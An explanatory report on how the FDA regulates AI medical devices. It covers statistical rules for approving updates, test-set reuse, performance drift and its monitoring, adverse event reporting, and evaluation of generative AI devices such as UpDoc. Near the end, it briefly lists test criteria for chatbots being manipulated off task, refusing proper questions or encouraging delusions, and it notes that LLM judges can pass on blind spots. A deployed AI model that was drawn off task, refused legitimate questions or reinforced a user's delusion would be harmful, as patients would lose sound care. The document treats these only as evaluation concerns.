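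This rule requires each version to be better at something, but performance can still decline over a series of updates. Feng and colleagues simulated a company whose updates alternated between giving up some sensitivity to gain specificity and doing the reverse. With a margin of 5 points, each version was 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but both measures would be 1.25 points lower after two updates and 6.25 points lower after ten. When the simulated policy compared each version only with the latest approved one, both measures ended well below where they started.

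A bad version can also pass by chance. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a bad version and a company submits 20 of them, the probability that at least one passes is about 64%.

Comparing new versions only with the original has a different weakness in that a device can lose everything it has gained. In another simulation, the company's proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. A policy that made only this comparison did about as badly as approving everything, because even the poor versions were better than the original.

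The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose is to compare each new version with every version approved so far. Take a device that starts with a sensitivity of 90%, improves to 95% and then has ten more updates. With a margin of 2 points, and leaving chance aside, the rules allow these results:

| Each version must be within 2 points of | Lowest sensitivity after ten more updates |
|---|---|
| The latest version | 75% |
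| The original | 88% |
| The original and the latest version | 88% |
| Every earlier version | 93% |

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the most recent version before it. This prevents the worst outcome and slows any decline, but performance could still fall from 95% to 88% over four updates. A company could prevent this by also comparing each update with its best version so far, which would take little extra work if it tests all versions on the same scans.

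To limit bad approvals that happen by chance, Feng and colleagues also give the company an error budget. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals over a window of 15 rounds could not exceed 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget, which the company gets back once the test falls outside the window. If the company spread the budget evenly over 15 tests, each test could have an error rate of only about 1.3% and would need more patients than a test at the usual 5%. A second policy adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than an earlier benchmark, but not when a version is merely approved. Otherwise, a company could build up its budget by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

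In simulations, both policies prevented most of the decline and still approved many good updates. But when proposals alternately improved and declined, the simple comparison with the latest version gave the highest average accuracy, because its looser tests approved improvements sooner.

These results also assume that patients and equipment stay the same. If they change, a version that looks worse this month may be better next month, and old data are no longer a reliable guide. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this harder case, where earlier methods of controlling errors fail.

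### Using the same test twice

Both IDx-DR and Fibresolve had updates tested on the same patients as the original. The drawback is that the test gets easier to pass. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the bleed detector, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tests each on the same 150 bleeds. By luck alone, some will do better than others. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94.5% on average. The company releases that version and honestly reports the score, but in hospitals the software still finds 90% of bleeds. (Versions of the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect would usually be smaller.)

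Developers can cause the same problem without running 20 versions at once. If they see which scans version 2 got wrong and design version 3 to fix those errors, version 3 will do better on this test than on new patients, even if no test scan enters the training data.

The FDA asks companies to keep test data away from developers and, if they plan to reuse it, to explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. Reporting only a pass or fail and replacing some of the scans each year both help. Feng and colleagues would go further by testing each version only on data collected after the company has proposed it, which the developers cannot have seen.

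Collecting new test data for every update would be hard for Fibresolve. The diagnoses of its 300 test patients are unusually reliable because surgeons had taken a lung tissue sample from 95% of them, and nobody wants to repeat that surgery each time. Reusing the same test set for years is much harder to justify for common conditions where experts can read a scan in minutes.

### How many devices have plans?

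Most AI devices don't have a plan. Almarie and colleagues studied 168 AI devices from 2024 and found a plan in the public summaries of 28 (17%). Fifteen of those were radiology devices, but they made up only 12% of the radiology devices studied. Four of the ten neurology devices had plans, as did three of the five in anaesthesiology. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* reports a former FDA official's count of about three dozen authorisations with plans in total, mostly in cardiovascular medicine and radiology.

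The share may not have grown since. IntuitionLabs, citing another company's figures, puts it at 10% of new clearances by 2025, but this is weak evidence of a decline because the two counts may have used different methods. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) also reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum that found most manufacturers were not using plans and called this a "missed opportunity".

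It is harder to find out what the plans allow, because Almarie and colleagues did not sort them by type of change. The known examples vary. Fibresolve's plan let the company add new inputs, and Innolitics' *AI/ML Medical Device FDA Clearances Week 52 2025* describes an automated diabetes controller whose plan covers future software updates. Having a plan also doesn't mean that a company has used it.

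Several things could explain the low numbers. Ropes & Gray point out that a plan takes a lot of work at the start, and that it is unclear whether this leads to faster updates. A company has to predict which changes it will want and design the tests for them while also trying to get its first version authorised. The FDA encourages companies to discuss difficult cases with its reviewers beforehand, which Ropes & Gray think could lead to inconsistent advice and put some companies off. Baumhardt regrets that a company can't add its first plan through a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a maker's own device. Some companies may also not expect to make significant changes.

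### Has the FDA authorised a device that keeps learning?

The FDA has probably not authorised a device that updates itself automatically, although no public statement settles the question. While Robert Califf was FDA commissioner, Citeline's *Califf Says US FDA’s Role In Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Development Is ‘Convener'* reported that the hundreds of AI products the agency had authorised had "closed" algorithms, which cannot change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, described most current devices as using fixed algorithms but named no exceptions. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA said only that it "will consider" plans for automatic updates, and it advised companies to talk to its reviewers first.

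The answer also depends on what counts as learning. An insulin controller might use a fixed formula to adjust its doses as it collects more readings from a patient. Its model is still locked, because the same history of readings always produces the same dose, whereas an adaptive model would change the formula itself.

### Are plans too narrow or too permissive?

King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) argues that change control plans are too narrow and that the FDA allows continuous learning in name only, because a company must still test the entire device after each change. That is a serious obstacle for a model that changes every day. The FDA's glossary also describes continual learning as a process in which the maker typically validates changes, whereas the international standard it draws on mentions only ongoing training during use. Under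 the FDA's definition, an adaptive model could face much the same burden as a locked one. The law firm suggests that software installed alongside the device might do the testing automatically.

Automation would save labour but would not provide more cases to test on. A hospital that finds 100 bleeds a month would need six months to collect the 600 used in the test above, and experts would have to confirm each one. A model that changes every night would go through about 180 versions in that time. A company could pool data from many hospitals, but that wouldn't help it test versions specific to one hospital. For most diagnostic software, the main obstacle to continuous learning is the number of confirmed cases, and looser rules would mean releasing versions whose accuracy nobody had measured. The criticism is stronger for devices whose results can be checked quickly. For example, a program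 that predicts a patient's blood glucose an hour ahead can compare its predictions with actual readings throughout the day.

Other critics think the rules leave too much to the maker. The company runs the tests, decides whether a version has passed and keeps the results in its own files, so the FDA may not see them before patients are affected. The FDA does agree the pass mark in advance, and a company that ignores it is breaking the law, but this is a safeguard only if the pass mark is demanding. The FDA has set no general limit on how much accuracy an update may lose, and the 10 points it allowed Fibresolve suggest that it can be generous.

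The guidance also has gaps where companies use AI to choose updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers developers who use a language model as a judge to score candidate versions. If the judge has a blind spot, the developer will keep choosing versions that share it. The FDA has set no standard for validating such judges, and the paper proposes that makers carry out an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge selected. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this is practical. A plan is of limited use if the device relies on another company's foundation model, because that company may change the model without the device maker's agreement.

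Lawyers disagree about who is liable when an update harms someone. Premarket approval shields manufacturers from many lawsuits under state law. One lawyer told Bloomberg Law that this protection should cover a device that keeps learning, as long as its changes stay within what the FDA approved. Another called it an "open question" what happens if the changes go further. Few AI devices have premarket approval, so for now the issue affects few companies.

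Some in the industry want to go much further than change control plans. The developer Harrison.ai, for example, has asked the FDA to exempt certain types of radiology software from 510(k) review. A plan at least requires the maker to commit to a test before it knows the result. But an update under a plan needs no new authorisation, so it doesn't get its own entry on the FDA's list or its own public summary. Researchers can examine Fibresolve's second version because its maker chose to publish the results.

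## How would anyone know that a device has stopped working well?

A change control plan lets a company fix a model quickly, but the company first has to find out that the model needs fixing. Performance drift is a change in a model's accuracy after release, caused by changes in patients, equipment or clinical practice. It usually produces no error message, and the FDA's system for reporting problems after sale developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants.

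### How an unchanged model gets worse

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data and hospital infrastructure among the causes of drift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the link between their characteristics and the disease stays the same. In concept drift, that link changes.

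If a hospital that uses the bleed detector opens a clinic for elderly people who have had falls, the software may do worse on their scans, which show more shrunken brains and old strokes than the training scans did. This kind of change in the inputs is called covariate shift. A new scanner, or new settings on the old one, can have a similar effect because the images look different.

Concept drift is easier to see in software that reads patients' records. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, so a model learns to treat the order as a warning sign. The hospital then decides to run the test on every patient who arrives at the emergency department. The order no longer indicates that a doctor suspects sepsis, but the model still treats it as a warning. Even a clerical change can matter, because the model may treat every result as missing if the laboratory renames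 the test in the record system.

A model can also distort the data used to check and retrain it. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alarm will look false in the records. A company that retrains on those records trains the model to treat the warning signs as harmless.

The effects can be large. Google's mammography model needed a new alarm threshold at the British sites that tried it, and Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems. The Epic results compare health systems rather than one hospital over time, but a hospital whose patients changed as much as patients differ between those systems would be using the wrong threshold without knowing it. RSNA (2026), a society of radiologists and other imaging professionals, told the FDA that even minor changes in data or clinical context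 can alter a model's output enough to matter for patients, though it gave no figures.

### What makers and hospitals must report

After a device goes on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of individual events, which manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must file. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries linked to its device, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

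Makers must also investigate complaints, which may lead to a report or a recall. The FDA has limited control even after a recall begins. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended assessing whether the FDA needs power to make companies follow its advice on recall strategy.

All of this depends on someone recognising a problem, and a missed finding doesn't look like a malfunction. Suppose the bleed detector fails to flag a scan with a small bleed. The radiologist reaches the scan two hours later than if it had been flagged, finds the bleed and arranges treatment. The maker has stated a sensitivity of 90%, so everyone expects the software to miss 10% of bleeds. If it now misses 15%, nobody could tell from a single miss.

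Babic and colleagues make the same point about software that estimates probabilities. If the software gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. A hospital can only discover this by looking at the whole group, while the reporting system handles one event at a time. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it, which nobody has to report.

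### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices with 510(k) clearance. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. Of these reports, 857 (91%) described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths.

Two products account for 63% of the reports: a bioMérieux system that identifies microorganisms grown from patients' samples (319) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this seems inconsistent with their own table, in which the four largest device types account for 82%. Either way, the reports contain almost no information about most AI devices. The category for software that triages scans, which would include the bleed detector, had two reports in the whole period, though such software must have missed far more findings than that.

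The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 13% |

(The 73% may be an error, since the paper's counts are 610 out of 943, or 65%.) Location matters particularly for AI because a model may fail at one hospital and work well at another. Manufacturers sometimes try to get the missing information but can't. In one case, DarioHealth recorded that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

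Some report labels are misleading too. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, but in neither report did the family indicate that the device had played a part. One injury report concerned a heart analysis by the company HeartFlow that wrongly came back negative. The patient then had serious chest pain and needed urgent care. HeartFlow found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Several glucose "malfunctions" were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

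The number of reports is also a poor measure of risk. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so 275 reports could be a lot or very few. A company that reports diligently will look worse than one that doesn't. Even a low count can include serious failures. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

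Lin and colleagues found that 5.2% of the AI devices they studied had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, lower rates than for 510(k) devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, which would be unsurprising for software that only measures things on a scan, but the rates would also be this low if nobody noticed the errors.

Babic and colleagues suggest that makers file a quarterly update whenever they significantly change the training data or the conditions in which customers use the device. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. This would help with changes the maker knows about. But as the researchers concede, patients can change without the maker's knowledge, and detecting this requires monitoring.

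### Watching inputs and outputs

The easiest kind of monitoring doesn't require diagnoses. A hospital records what goes into the model during the first few months, such as patients' ages, the make of scanner and the brightness of the images, and then compares each later month with that baseline. A program can run these checks every day, and someone investigates if, for example, the share of patients over 80 rises from 10% to 25% or a field the model relies on starts coming in blank.

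This method raises alarms about harmless changes and can miss harmful ones. For example, if a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, patients' pulse and blood pressure readings look the same, but a different set of patients counts as having it.

A second method is to watch the software's outputs, such as the share of scans it flags. This catches sudden failures. If the bleed detector normally flags 18% of scans and starts flagging 40%, the hospital will know within a day.

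It is much worse at catching a gradual loss of sensitivity. Among the 1,000 patients used earlier, 100 of them ill, software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags 180 people. If its sensitivity falls to 85%, it flags 175. About six fewer ill patients would cause the same drop, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the software or the patients had changed. Even distinguishing a flag rate of 17.5% from one of 18% would take about 36,000 scans. If only 1% of patients were ill, detecting the same fall in sensitivity from the flag rate would take more than two million.

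### Checking against confirmed diagnoses

The only direct way to measure sensitivity is to compare the software's output with the right answer. For the bleed detector, a hospital could do it like this:

1. It decides what counts as a bleed, for example the radiologist's final report or the agreement of two experts.
2. It collects every patient with a confirmed bleed over some period, whether or not the software flagged the scan.
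3. It counts how many of them the software flagged.
4. It compares that number with a limit that it set in advance.

The number of patients needed depends on how small a loss the hospital wants to detect and how often it will accept being wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall (the test's power). For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the usual approximation is

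n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 252

where *n* is the number of confirmed bleeds, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. So the hospital needs about 250 bleeds. Software that still has a sensitivity of 90% should flag about 225 of them. The hospital might investigate if it flags 217 or fewer, which would happen by chance 5% or 6% of the time. If sensitivity has really fallen to 85%, the count will be that low about 80% of the time.

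Most patients don't have a bleed, so the number of scans is far larger.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients, if 10% are ill | Patients, if 1% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 14,700 | 147,000 |
| 85% | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 80% | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |

A hospital that does 1,000 head scans a month, with bleeds on 1% of them, would need 25 months to detect a fall in the software's sensitivity to 85%. By then the software would have missed 12 or 13 extra bleeds. If one patient in ten is Black, detecting the same fall for Black patients alone would take about 20 years.

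A rise in false alarms is much easier to detect. The same hospital sees about 990 patients without a bleed each month, so it could detect a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% in little more than a week. Hospitals are therefore likely to notice an increase in false alarms long before they notice an increase in missed bleeds, which is more dangerous.

Testing more often doesn't solve the problem. A hospital that runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can lower the chance of a false alarm on each test, but then each test needs more cases.

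The answers used to check the software can also be wrong or missing. If a hospital follows up only the patients whom the software flags, it learns how many flags are correct but nothing about the cases the software missed. If radiologists search unflagged scans less carefully, as some did in the experiments on automation bias, they can miss the same cases the software missed, and those errors go uncounted.

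Devices that work without a specialist, such as IDx-DR, are even harder to check, because no doctor looks at the photographs of patients who get a negative result. In IDx-DR's trial, about 4% of those patients had disease that the software had missed. If sensitivity fell by five percentage points and the disease were as common as in the trial, that figure would rise to about 6%. A specialist would have to examine roughly 1,000 photographs with negative results to detect the increase.

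### Who should do the monitoring?

The maker is an obvious candidate to notice, because it knows the software and may have customers all over the country. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". But the draft is not binding, and a maker usually sees at most the scans, not the final diagnoses, which are in the hospital's records. It also has a commercial reason not to look too closely for problems. RSNA adds that radiology departments often run several companies' tools at once, and no single vendor can see how they affect one another.

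Hospitals have the diagnoses, but many see too few cases of any one disease to measure a device's sensitivity quickly. The cost of checking depends mainly on whether usable diagnoses are already recorded. If the radiologists' reports are good enough, a program can extract the diagnoses from them at little expense. If an expert had to reread all 25,000 scans in the example at five minutes each, checking one product once would take about 2,100 hours, or a year of full-time work.

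*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the health policy think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes limiting extra monitoring to devices whose output is unpredictable and whose errors could seriously harm patients. Paragon expects that hospitals won't adopt monitoring that burdens their staff. Its proposal seems a sensible way to save money, provided "unpredictable" includes drift, because a locked model's accuracy can decay even though it always gives the same output for the same scan.

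Paragon Health Institute proposes two checks. One is to rerun the device on existing test data periodically. This would reveal whether an update, or a supplier's change to an underlying model, had altered the results, but it wouldn't detect drift in a locked model, which always gets the same score on the same data. The other is to combine results from many health systems in a registry and look for worrying trends.

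If 25 hospitals each see ten bleeds a month, a registry that pools their data collects 250 cases in one month, which would take a single hospital 25 months. But a pooled average can hide a serious failure at one hospital. If a new scanner cuts sensitivity to 50% at one hospital and the others stay at 90%, the average falls only to 88.4%. The registry would also have to look at each hospital separately, where a fall that large would show up in a few dozen cases.

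Independent testing laboratories, often called assurance laboratories, are a fourth option. A laboratory could keep a set of scans that no company had seen and test rival products on it, which would help hospitals choose between them. It could also test each update before release. But unless hospitals regularly supplied scans from recent patients, the laboratory would measure performance only on its own set and would miss drift that occurs in hospitals.

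None of these bodies can do the job alone. A workable arrangement would probably have hospitals supply the diagnoses, a registry pool them, and the maker investigate and repair faults. Getting hospitals to share the data is the hardest part, since the benefit goes largely to patients at other hospitals.

### The FDA asks for advice

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that companies test many of these devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments." It asked which measures people use, where they get their data, what prompts them to investigate further, how users' behaviour affects performance over time and what obstacles they face. It was most interested in methods already widely used in clinics. Comments were due by 1 December,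 and the agency stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

The American College of Radiology sent information on most of these topics, including measures, data sources and triggers. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association accepted that the FDA should clear AI devices under the same risk-based system as other devices, but saw gaps after deployment. It asked the agency to update adverse event reporting to deal with bias, drift and invented output.

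RSNA made more detailed demands in February 2026, when it opposed a petition to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. It wants vendors and users to be able to report deviations in performance directly to the FDA, even when no patient has been harmed. It would make change control plans compulsory and give users a formal way to request changes to them. Vendors would also have to publish version histories and keep old versions available, so that a hospital could run the same scan through the old and new versions and see what had changed. This would make faults easier to trace, but only once someone suspected one.

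In a discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) has since described several ways to monitor devices in proportion to their risk. Monitoring would matter more if the agency accepted greater uncertainty about generative AI devices before they are sold, as some propose.

### Does the FDA need new powers?

Device makers generally think the existing rules are sufficient. AdvaMed (2025), their main trade association, describes the current framework as comprehensive and as covering AI devices throughout their life. According to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, AdvaMed and the American Hospital Association both told a member of Congress in 2024 that existing rules could accommodate AI. The hospital association's later letter doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the FDA might be able to improve its reporting system without a new law. RSNA wants Congress to give the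 FDA explicit authority over continuous monitoring and drift reporting.

The FDA could presumably already require monitoring when it creates a new class II device type, because the special controls for a type can include performance standards and patient registries. Adding such a requirement to the many existing types would be more work. And no power over manufacturers, existing or new, would by itself give them the hospitals' diagnoses, which they need to measure sensitivity.

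GAO's *Federal Regulation* (2024) reported that FDA officials thought updated powers would help them regulate AI devices but had not clearly told Congress which changes they wanted. GAO recommended that they write down the changes and send them to Congress. The FDA agreed, and in May 2024 it told a House subcommittee that it needed additional authority. But its legislative proposals for the 2027 fiscal year, published in April 2026, included none on AI devices, and GAO still counts the recommendation as partially addressed.

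Congress has also asked the FDA directly whether it needs new legal powers to monitor how well and how safely AI devices work once they are in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the instruction was tied to the FDA's 2026 appropriations and gave the agency 90 days to report. Those appropriations became law on 12 November 2025 through U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), so the report was due by 10 February 2026.

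The FDA does not appear to have published the report. The Congressional Research Service described the instruction in June, four months after the deadline, but mentioned no findings. The FDA may have sent something to Congress privately. If it did, the report probably didn't settle which authorities the agency might need, because the FDA told GAO in July 2026 that it was still evaluating that question.

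## How should generative AI devices be tested?

The bleed detector in the earlier examples only decides whether to flag a head scan, so its maker can run it on a few thousand scans, compare each result with the right answer and calculate sensitivity and specificity. A generative AI device, which uses a generative model such as a large language model to produce its output, might question a patient, write a report and recommend a treatment in the same session, so testing one task on one dataset would miss most of what it does.

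### Why the usual test falls short

Generative AI devices are hard to test because users can type or say anything. Even software that considers only 30 yes-or-no symptoms has more than a billion possible combinations of inputs, and real patients also leave things out, use their own words and change the subject. According to FDA slides, open-ended inputs and outputs make even the intended use hard to define. Users may ask about things outside that use, so the maker of a diabetes app should test how it responds to a question about chest pain.

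A generative AI device can also give different answers to the same question. If it gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a tester who asks the question ten times still has a 35% chance of missing the problem.

Generative models sometimes produce made-up statements ("hallucinations") that read as fluently as true ones. The bleed detector can only miss a bleed or raise a false alarm, but a model that drafts radiology reports can describe an old fracture that isn't there or a comparison with an earlier scan that doesn't exist, and testers can't list every such error in advance. Rare errors also take many tests to find. If testers see no dangerous statement in 300 independent conversations, they can be 95% confident only that such statements occur in fewer than about 1% of conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 conversations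 without a dangerous statement.

Many companies also build their product on another company's foundation model. They may not know what data the model was trained on, and the supplier can replace the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other parts that can change, including prompts, guardrails and the way the software retrieves documents. A test result applies only to the combination of parts that the company tested.

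### UpDoc, a cleared app that talks to patients

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Its maker bills it as the first cleared device with a language model that talks to patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model. It describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service". The company's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, adds more detail. The product works roughly like this:

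1. A clinician sets up the patient's plan in a web portal, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient tells the app, by voice, chat or keypad, about glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms.
3. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. By default it cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time.
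4. The app gives the patient the new instruction. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the FDA had not cleared an autonomous AI physician.

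UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients operate with a keypad. The company tested its software, its cybersecurity, and whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but it did no clinical study. Neither document reports how often the app records something the patient didn't say, which is the main risk a language model adds here. If a patient says her fasting glucose was 115 and the app records 150, the algorithm will calculate correctly from the wrong number and may raise her dose. The default limit would contain the harm from one such error, since a dose of 30 units couldn't rise by more than 6.

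UpDoc also has a change control plan. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan treats adding Spanish or Mandarin as a change to the user interface. That is reasonable for an app with buttons, but UpDoc may understand patients less well if it also talks with them in the new language.

Six months after the FDA cleared UpDoc, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". Both probably missed UpDoc because its public documents don't describe it as generative AI. The FDA also classifies it under a regulation named after a calculator for lung function, so an analyst searching the records for language models would not find it.

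The count also depends on how generative AI is defined. If the generative model itself has to produce the medical advice, UpDoc doesn't qualify, because its doses come from a formula. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's much broader definition, which covers any model that generates "derived synthetic content", including images. Read literally, that might include some of the scanner software already on the FDA's list. The safest conclusion is that the FDA has cleared at least one product that contains a language model, by its maker's account, but has announced no device in which such a model makes the medical decision.

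### Two advisory committee meetings

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024 to discuss how generative AI may affect the safety and effectiveness of devices. Aldo Badano of the FDA said the main difficulties included defining what a product is for, overseeing systems that adapt, and dealing with hallucinations.

According to RAPS, the panel did not agree on whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that use the products should be accountable. Some members questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local oversight probably mattered more than national oversight because values differ from place to place. He also warned that a humanlike style gives users an impression of real intelligence, "whether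 there is real intelligence or not".

At the public hearing, speakers called for stronger regulation of consumer health devices that use generative AI, including clear notices to users and prompt removal of unsafe products. According to the FDA's summary, the American Medical Association focused on transparency, validation, fit with clinical work, and privacy and security. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that, in written comments, AdvaMed defended the existing rules here too, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to market.

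The committee's second meeting, in November 2025, was about mental health. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI* reports that the committee discussed clinical evidence, generative AI and products that combine diagnosis with treatment. Experts wanted the FDA to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from prescription products used under a clinician's supervision, and to distinguish medical devices more clearly from wellness products.

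The line between wellness products and medical devices is especially hard to draw for chatbots. A chatbot sold for "stress relief" can have the same conversation with a severely depressed user as one sold to treat depression. Chatbots are also harder to test, because the whole conversation is the treatment. A reply that would be harmless by itself may do damage as the twentieth in a series that encourages a user's delusion.

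### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA covers this subject most fully in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that it does not set expectations for the evidence in future applications or address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

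Companies may have to wait a long time for anything firmer than a discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points to the change control plan, which took years to go from discussion paper to guidance. In the meantime, the FDA made policy one product at a time, authorising the first plans as early as 2020. If it does so again, companies will learn what the FDA accepts from clearances like UpDoc's before any guidance is issued.

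#### Two axes of risk

The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts. At the low end, it only gives information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. It may also direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision or act entirely by itself. The other axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Four of the examples that Innolitics reports from the paper fit on the grid roughly as follows.

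| Function | What the software does | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Directs the user | Limited |
| Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs the user | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts by itself | Moderate |
| Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke | Acts by itself | Severe |

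The stroke software is clearly the riskiest of the four, and the rash adviser is the least risky. The grid alone can't rank the other two, because one acts more independently and the other could do more harm. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the scheme to the international standard for managing device risks, in which risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm.

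The FDA judges an output by what it does in practice, so an instruction still counts as an instruction if it includes "talk to your doctor." The agency also suggests judging a conversation as a whole, since a chat that begins with general information may end by telling the user what to do. Tools for patients might count as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mentions the same concern about generalists who use software in a specialist field.

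Sending too many people to hospital also counts as harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask an app about chest pain and 50 of them need emergency care. An app that sends everyone to hospital misses nobody but sends 950 people who didn't need to go, some of whom will delay treatment for the 50.

The paper's grid rates advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as high-risk, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc, which gives patients that kind of instruction, without a clinical study. The two positions are compatible if the deciding factor is that a fixed algorithm sets the dose, since the FDA already had experience with similar calculators. They would conflict if a language model chose the dose.

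Covington points out that the paper doesn't match regions of the grid to particular tests or to the three legal risk classes. The paper also leaves open whether a given generative product is a device.

#### Ten things to test

The FDA's main proposal is a "competency-based" evaluation, modelled on how the medical profession examines and supervises doctors. A chatbot, like a doctor, cannot be tested on every possible case, so the maker would first benchmark the device by running large numbers of standard tests without patients. These tests would cover whichever of ten elements suit the device's purpose and risk.

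| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon it advises urgent care as symptoms develop, and how often it does so needlessly |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Whether manipulation or a long chat can draw it off its task, and whether it refuses proper questions |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Whether it sounds certain about disputed or outdated facts |
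| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, unusual patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language and empathy, without pressure or encouragement to over-rely on it |
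| Generalisability | Consistency | The same advice when a tester repeats, rewords or reorders the question |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Accents, dialects, reading levels and demographic groups |
| Agentic | Acting safely over several steps | Noticing when a tool fails, and asking a person before doing anything irreversible |

To test the first element, a tester might play a patient with a headache who mentions a fever in the third message and a stiff neck in the fifth, and record when the device advises going to hospital. Repeating this 20 times with different wording would also test consistency.

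The maker would have to test "the final user-facing device, as configured", because the foundation model's score doesn't reflect the effects of the instructions, filters and documents around it. The maker would also set its test methods and pass marks before testing. Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set pass marks for a product whose outputs vary, and thinks this question should have come before the others.

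The paper warns of three problems with testing devices on public question sets. The questions may have been in the model's training data (contamination), every model may already score too high for the test to distinguish between them (saturation), or the questions may not represent the patients who will use the device. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could maintain test sets and run some of the evaluation. A shared test would let reviewers compare products directly, but its owner would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

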